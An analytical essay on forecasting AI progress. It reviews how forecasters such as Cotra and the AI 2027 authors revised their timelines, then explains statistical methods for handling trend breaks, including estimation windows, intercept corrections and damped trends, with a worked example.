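Other readers drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-5. When tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*, one reply called them strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, a scenario published that April. The curve put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another reply noted that the scenario required a score of 85% that month on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and the best model had about 75%. Both replies were right about 2025, but a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the jump Greenblatt had been watching for, then arrived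 six to eight months late.

### A 24-hour forecast

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Ajeya Cotra made on 14 January 2026 of the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

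The median forecast was a blend of the long-run and recent trends, with only about one-sixth of the weight on the recent one. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings. Between late November 2025 and the end of 2026, the long-run trend gives 2.05 doublings, while the recent trend of doubling every four months gives 3.3 and a horizon of nearly 50 hours, which was above the forecast's 80th percentile.

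By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four of them reliably. METR estimated that each of these tasks would take a person over 8 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

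A higher starting point explains less than half of this revision. At the growth rate implied in January, 12 hours would grow to about 43 hours. Reaching 100 hours requires doubling every three and a half months, so Cotra had also switched almost completely to the recent trend.

Cotra had another reason to expect fast growth. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people, but a months-long project is usually made up of smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore complete much longer projects by handing out the pieces and keeping good records. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

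Both forecasts lay above the 16 hours that METR's suite could measure reliably, but the Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points more than GPT-5. At the original rate of 5 points per doubling, that is 4.8 doublings, which implies a time horizon of about 100 hours. An error of 4 points in either direction gives a range of 57 to 170 hours. The January forecast's median was therefore almost certainly too low, and its 80th percentile probably was too. The March guess looks about right for well-specified software tasks.

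In January Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters thought this was a bit high, but in March Cotra again thought it was about right. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

### The AI 2027 authors

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates more often, and in both directions. *AI 2027* showed AI going from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The team thought this was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of two team members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.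 The April 2026 dates below are calculated from a later update, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | New models of AI timelines |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to a model; signs that AI slowed some programmers down; discussion with Greenblatt |
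| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model, plus personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |

For years, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates earlier. Kokotajlo's went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, and Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031. Both then moved their dates later through 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

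The reversal in April was only partly about the trend. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly discusses the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, this lower requirement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

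In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had to account for Claude Mythos Preview in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had started to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so uplift minus one had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's old trend, they recalculated as if it had come out when that trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

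These choices shift the forecast by about a year. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus one had to grow 19-fold, or by 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes two months, the milestone arrives in spring 2027. At 3.5 months it arrives in November 2027, and at five months in May 2028. The correction treated the jump as gains that had come early. By November Anthropic's scores were well above the old trend, so in hindsight the correction looks too strong.

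The next revision was the largest. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of this before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

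One of the forecasters' methods keeps only the simulations in which the total speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026, and gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But METR's own range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3. If the model's median had been 1.2, with a spread about as wide as the uncertainty in METR's estimate, the best combined estimate would be about 1.4, and simulations matching that would presumably give a later date. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these also rely on Anthropic's own data, so they aren't fully independent.

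In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. In August they estimated 70–90%, but they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions.

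### Tournaments

Forecasters who review their own predictions choose which ones to discuss. Tournaments avoid this by fixing the questions in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one for superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) and experts in various fields. Some questions were about AI benchmarks in mid-2025.

| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
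|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9% | 21% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2% | 9% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. Their usual caution about dramatic change, which helps on most political questions, seems to have hurt them here. But improvements in the same language models drove all four results, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of how today's forecasters handle a jump.

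An earlier contest had more varied results. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks a year ahead. They expected 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50% and 68%. Lifland, who also forecast these benchmarks, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" both. Of the other two, which people seldom mention, video recognition was within about two points of the forecast, and resistance to deliberately misleading images improved less than the forecasters expected.

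Forecasters may soon be able to get a second opinion from AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best people and might be the wrong tool. But doing well on general questions does not make these agents good at predicting AI, and they have the same short records to learn from as human forecasters.

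### Slow updating and overreaction

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect their median to move earlier next year, they should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests slow updating. Lifland's five recorded revisions between 2021 and April 2025 all moved his forecast earlier. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would be 1 in 16. Lifland has named one likely cause, his habit of discounting short timelines because people who work on AI safety tend to hold them.

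Overreaction shows up as too much movement back and forth. For a forecast $p$ of a yes-or-no event, the uncertainty can be written as $p(1-p)$. If today's forecast $p_0$ is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts $p_1$, then

$$E\big[(p_1-p_0)^2\big] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\big[p_1(1-p_1)\big].$$

Economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test for overreaction on the fact that, when a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in the forecast add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), so the squared changes should total about 0.16 on average by the time the answer is known. Moving from 20% to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again already adds up to 0.27 before the question is resolved. One such path could be bad luck, but the same pattern over many questions would show overreaction.

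AI 2027's revisions since 2025 look somewhat like this, but published medians cannot confirm it or rule it out. The revisions corrected the models and changed which milestone they emphasised, and both can move a date without any news about AI. Cotra's record is also ambiguous, because a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one outcome in five to land above the 80th percentile.

### Surprises that people remember

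Surprised forecasters are more likely to write about their forecasts, which distorts the record. In a set of 100 well-calibrated forecasts with ranges like Cotra's, progress will be faster than the range in 20 cases and slower in 20. If everyone in the first group writes about it but only a quarter of the second group does, readers will see 20 articles about underestimating AI and 5 about overestimating it, and will wrongly conclude that the forecasters were too cautious.

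A different choice of cases leads to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September, five of its eleven had been settled and only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2% chance. The four failures all expected too much too soon, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of the loudest will include many that were too bold.

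### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position within a year and a half. In June 2025, Patel argued that AGI was not around the corner because models could not learn on the job, and a month later gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

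Patel's main new evidence came from mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026 one had spent 88 hours solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel concedes Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful new questions, but replies that it solved the problem without that ability. Patel also thinks AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that works and can test one by running it. AI could therefore make a lot of progress by persistently searching through ideas from neighbouring fields.

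The argument depends on how similar the two fields are. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a training method takes scarce chips, and a result from a small run may not hold in a large one. Models also remain weak at the judgement-heavy research tasks METR added in November. Patel still has the earlier concern about learning, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Patel has changed position on how soon AI research could produce models that can.

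Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the recent progress less weight. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They mainly disagree about whether better AI could keep improving AI research many times over with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it could. On this view, models can advance very fast without having started a self-sustaining feedback loop.

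Erdil's median forecast has also moved at least five years earlier, to 2040. The April 2025 episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes Erdil as expecting 2045 or later. Erdil's 2040 is also for a different outcome than Patel's 2030, because full automation of the economy requires more than AI that matches experts.

Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If Erdil's predictions come true and Kokotajlo's does not, the shorter timelines will look less plausible, but Patel's date of 2030 could still be right.

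## Making a forecast when the break is uncertain

A forecaster can give a number for next year without deciding whether the trend has broken. Suppose the latest point lies $J$ above the old line, and the forecaster gives a probability $p$ that the whole excess will last and $1-p$ that it will vanish. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then the old line plus $pJ$. In November 2026 the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was six points above Epoch AI's line. At even odds, the forecast for November 2027 is 185, halfway between the old trend's 182 and a level shift's 188. It misses by three points in either case, for a squared error of 9, while forecasting either 182 or 188 has an expected squared error of 18.

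Forecasters can handle a possible change in the growth rate in a similar way, by choosing how much weight to give older data.

### How much of the old record to use

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some of the data from before a break can give better forecasts than following the usual advice to discard it all.

Suppose that growth in each period equals an average rate plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the average rate changed from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$ at the break. The forecaster estimates current growth by averaging the $v_2$ readings since the break and the last $v_1$ readings before it, $v = v_1 + v_2$ in total. The old readings pull the estimate towards the old rate, which causes a bias of $(v_1/v)(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. But a longer window averages out more noise, and the variance of the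 estimate is $\sigma^2/v$. In units of $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\lambda^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{v}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\sigma}.$$

Adding old readings raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $v_1$ to zero gives the best share of old data:

$$\frac{v_1}{v} = \frac{1}{2\lambda^2 v_2}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the forecaster should use the whole record.

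If a time horizon's doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, its growth rises from 0.43 doublings a quarter to 0.83. If quarterly growth scatters by half a doubling, $\lambda$ is 0.81. Two quarters after the break, the best share of old data is 38%, or about one old quarter. The squared error is 0.50 using only the two new quarters, 0.41 after adding one old quarter, and 0.54 after adding ten. Once there are two years of new data, adding an old quarter reduces the error by only about 5%. For a smaller break, from 7 months to 5, using the whole record is still best after two quarters.

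In practice the forecaster knows neither the date nor the size of the break. When Pesaran and Timmermann put estimates of both into their version of the formula, the forecasts were generally slightly worse than those from post-break data alone. They also tried a method that requires no estimate of either, which was to fit the same model to many windows, all ending at the latest observation, and average the forecasts with equal weights.

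The table compares squared forecast errors with those from forecasts that use the whole record. The records are simulated, each with 100 observations and a break three-quarters of the way through.

| Size of break | Data after the estimated break | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% higher | 3% higher |
| Small | 14% lower | 21% lower |
| Large | 60% lower | 44% lower |

A large break is easy to date, so discarding the old data works well. When the break is small, the estimated date is often wrong, so averaging is safer.

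### Averaging over windows

Averaging across windows works because the newest observations are in every window and the oldest are only in the longest. If growth runs at the old pace for six quarters and the fast pace for two, windows covering the latest two, four and eight quarters give growth of 0.83, 0.63 and 0.53 doublings a quarter. Their average is 0.66, a doubling time of 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold growth a year. The latest two quarters get 58% of the weight without the forecaster having to decide when the break occurred.

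In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick analyse this method for a random walk whose drift changes. In simulations with 100 observations, averaging beat using only the data after an estimated break date when the change in drift was up to three-quarters of the noise, but did worse when the change equalled the noise. The change in the time-horizon example is 0.81 times the noise, which is between these sizes, so neither method has a clear advantage.

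They also forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures. The typical error was about 3% lower with averaging than with post-break data, but only 0.2% lower than with the whole record. Weekly returns are mostly noise, so no method had much room to improve.

### Restarting from the latest observation

A fitted trend line can keep missing in the same direction after a shift. *Seeing into the Future*, by Castle and Hendry, shows this with successive two-year forecasts of US output during the recession that began in 2007. Each new forecast headed back towards the old path, and output kept falling short of the forecasts. Castle and Hendry call such charts hedgehogs, because the forecasts stick out from the actual series like spines.

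A simple remedy, which Castle and Hendry call an intercept correction, is to add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the latest score is six points above the forecast line, the forecaster raises the whole line by six points. The new forecast starts from the latest score and grows at the old rate.

Restarting a forecast from the latest score makes it less accurate when that score is a fluke. Suppose that scores scatter around a known line with variance $\sigma^2$. One period ahead, a forecast from the line has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. A restarted forecast also includes the noise in the latest score, so its error is $2\sigma^2$. If the level has just shifted by $J$, the old line's error becomes $J^2+\sigma^2$, while the restarted forecast's error stays at $2\sigma^2$. Restarting is therefore better when the shift is larger than the usual scatter, $\sigma$.

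*On winning forecasting competitions in economics* explains why models that leave out economic causes can win at short horizons. If the test period follows a break, a crude method that adapts quickly can beat a careful model that still relies on the old average, so winning does not show that a method describes the process well.

Restarting the forecast corrects its level but not its slope. A forecaster who suspects an acceleration can also replace the old growth rate with the latest one, but a single quarter's growth is very noisy. Castle and Hendry show that averaging the last four growth rates markedly narrows the forecast range but makes the forecast slower to react to a real change.

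### Damped trends

A damped trend assumes that growth will weaken as the forecast extends further ahead. If current growth is $b$ per period and the damping factor $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T + b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h).$$

Forecasting competitions provide good evidence for damping. Organisers give entrants a set of time series, hold back the latest values and score the forecasts against them. The M3 competition had 3,003 series and its successor, M4, had 100,000. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, note that the Theta method, which halves the fitted trend, came first in M3 on one of the main accuracy measures. They advise dampening trends, averaging the forecasts of several reasonable methods, and including methods that adapt quickly after a break. Doornik, Castle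 and Hendry, in *Card forecasts for M4*, describe an entry that averages a damped trend with a simple model in which each value depends on the one before.

Simple forecasting methods have also done well. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, found that a damped trend performed about as well as more elaborate systems of forecasting rules. Clements and Hendry (2001), in *Explaining the results of the M3 forecasting competition*, were not surprised that simple methods and averaging forecasts did best in that competition, though the rankings depended on the accuracy measure and how far ahead the methods forecast.

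Most of these series grow far more slowly than AI capabilities. Halving the long-run trend in time horizons would reduce the forecast from 3.3-fold growth a year to 1.8-fold, even though the 3.3-fold rate is an average over several years. For AI it makes more sense to damp only the recent excess over the long-run trend. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7 adds 0.135 doublings a month. If that excess shrinks by 10% each month, it adds 0.87 doublings over a year to the 1.71 from the long-run trend, for sixfold growth in total.

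### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how wrong simple trend forecasts have been. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each forecast started from the latest cost and continued at the average past rate. These forecasts were more accurate on average than extending a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

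To test the method, they picked an earlier date, estimated the rate from the five yearly changes up to that date, and forecast every later year in the record. Repeating this for every possible date gave 8,212 forecasts.

The forecast error has two sources. Over $\tau$ years the future shocks accumulate, which contributes $\tau K^2$ to the squared error if each year's shock has a standard deviation of $K$. The estimated drift is also wrong, with a variance of $K^2/m$ if it comes from $m$ yearly changes, and over $\tau$ years this contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$. Because the forecaster has to estimate $K$ too, the expected squared error in units of the estimated $K^2$ is

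$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The table gives the square root of this, the typical error in units of $K$.

| Years ahead | From 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The actual squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. Their forecast errors also fell as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, which suggests that old data usually remained useful. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, so there was little need for damping over that range. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

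The model assumes a constant drift, so it allows for a jump in level but not for a lasting change in growth. Some of the 53 records contain such changes, which increased the measured errors. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A range based on their measured errors allows for breaks at the average rate in their data, but it is probably too narrow after a suspicious jump, when a break is more likely than usual.

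Their results also suggest that faster progress is less predictable. On average, $K$ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a typical shock would multiply or divide a year's growth by 2.5. Even with the drift known exactly, an 80% range for one year would run from no growth to about 11-fold growth, so a tenfold year could occur without a break. But this calculation applies a pattern in costs to a measure of capability, and even the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3-fold a year.

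A second forecasting method adds little if it fails when the first one does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging two forecasts helps more when they respond differently to a break, as a long-run trend and a restarted forecast do.

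### A 12-month forecast

In this example, the forecaster considers three possible paths for time horizons over the next year. Growth could return immediately to the old doubling time of 7 months, continue at the 3.6 months that METR measured from 2024, or stay fast for six months and then return to the old pace. The number of doublings in each case is

$$\frac{12}{7} = 1.71, \qquad \frac{12}{3.6} = 3.33, \qquad \frac{6}{3.6}+\frac{6}{7} = 2.52.$$

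These equal 3.3-fold, 10-fold and 5.8-fold growth.

The forecaster judges the weights to be 25% for the old pace, 35% for six fast months, and 40% for a full fast year. A break alarm should change these weights only as far as its false-positive rate justifies, and evidence about the cause may matter more. If each future score scatters around its path by half a doubling, as in earlier examples, the combined forecast has a median of 6.4-fold growth and an 80% range of 2.9-fold to 13-fold. For a model with a 10-hour horizon today, that means a median of 64 hours and a range of 29 to about 130 hours.

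Three months later, a new model scores exactly on the fast line. Its score is 0.40 doublings above the old-pace line, or 0.81 times the usual scatter. Under the old pace, this score is $e^{-0.81^2/2} = 0.72$ times as likely as under the fast one. The forecaster multiplies the old pace's 25% weight by 0.72 to get 18%. Rescaling the three weights to add up to 100% then raises it to 19%.

The table shows how much more the same observation would change the weights if it came later. Each row starts from the original weights and adds one model on the fast line.

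| When the model appears | Old pace | Six fast months | Fast year | Median growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new model yet | 25% | 35% | 40% | 6.4-fold |
| Month 3 | 19% | 38% | 43% | 6.8-fold |
| Month 6 | 8% | 43% | 49% | 7.4-fold |
| Month 9 | 2% | 38% | 60% | 8.1-fold |

The month-3 model barely changes the forecast. It makes the paths with six and twelve fast months more likely and the old pace less likely, but it provides no evidence about whether the fast pace will last, because the two fast paths are identical until month 6.

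The range is still too narrow if today's score is uncertain. Adding half a doubling of error to the starting point widens it to between 2.6-fold and 15-fold. The three paths also leave out a pull-forward, such as one where growth stops for six months and then resumes at the old pace. If the forecaster gives that path a 10% weight and scales down the original weights, the median falls to 5.9-fold. With an exact starting point, the bottom of the range falls from 2.9-fold to 2.2-fold.

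### A procedure for the next jump

The order of these steps matters because an error in the measure would make the later ones pointless. The examples use Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174.

1. Check the measure. Compare the new model with older ones on the same version of the index. If Claude Fable 5 also scores several points higher on the new version, subtract that gain before calculating the jump.

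2. Look for a break in independent series. The most useful ones have different tasks, different methods of grading and models from several developers. A second coding benchmark adds little if the same companies trained for both.

3. Identify the cause and estimate its limits. If a developer moved idle chips onto training, find out how many are left. If a new training method caused the jump, ask whether rivals have adopted it and how much further they can scale it. If AI assistance is speeding up research, look for faster progress in several companies that use it. When the cause is unclear, keep some weight on every plausible path.

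4. Write down in advance what would confirm or refute the break. By mid-May 2027, Epoch AI's old line will reach about 175. A level shift implies about 181, and a doubling of the growth rate to 28 points a year implies about 188. The forecaster could decide now that a top score below 178 will favour a return to the old line, a score above 184.5 will favour an acceleration, and anything in between will favour a level shift. Epoch's 90% interval for a recent model extends about 3 points either side, so measurement error would push a score past a given cutoff at most about 5% of the time. Models also deviate from their trend, so one score should shift the weights without settling the question. The forecaster should also fix the date and the version of the index in advance.

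5. Widen the forecast in the meantime, and publish the weights along with the median. People can then plan for the part of the range that matters to them. In the 10-hour example, safeguards should be ready for horizons of about 130 hours, while borrowers should check that they could repay their loans if horizons reach only 29.
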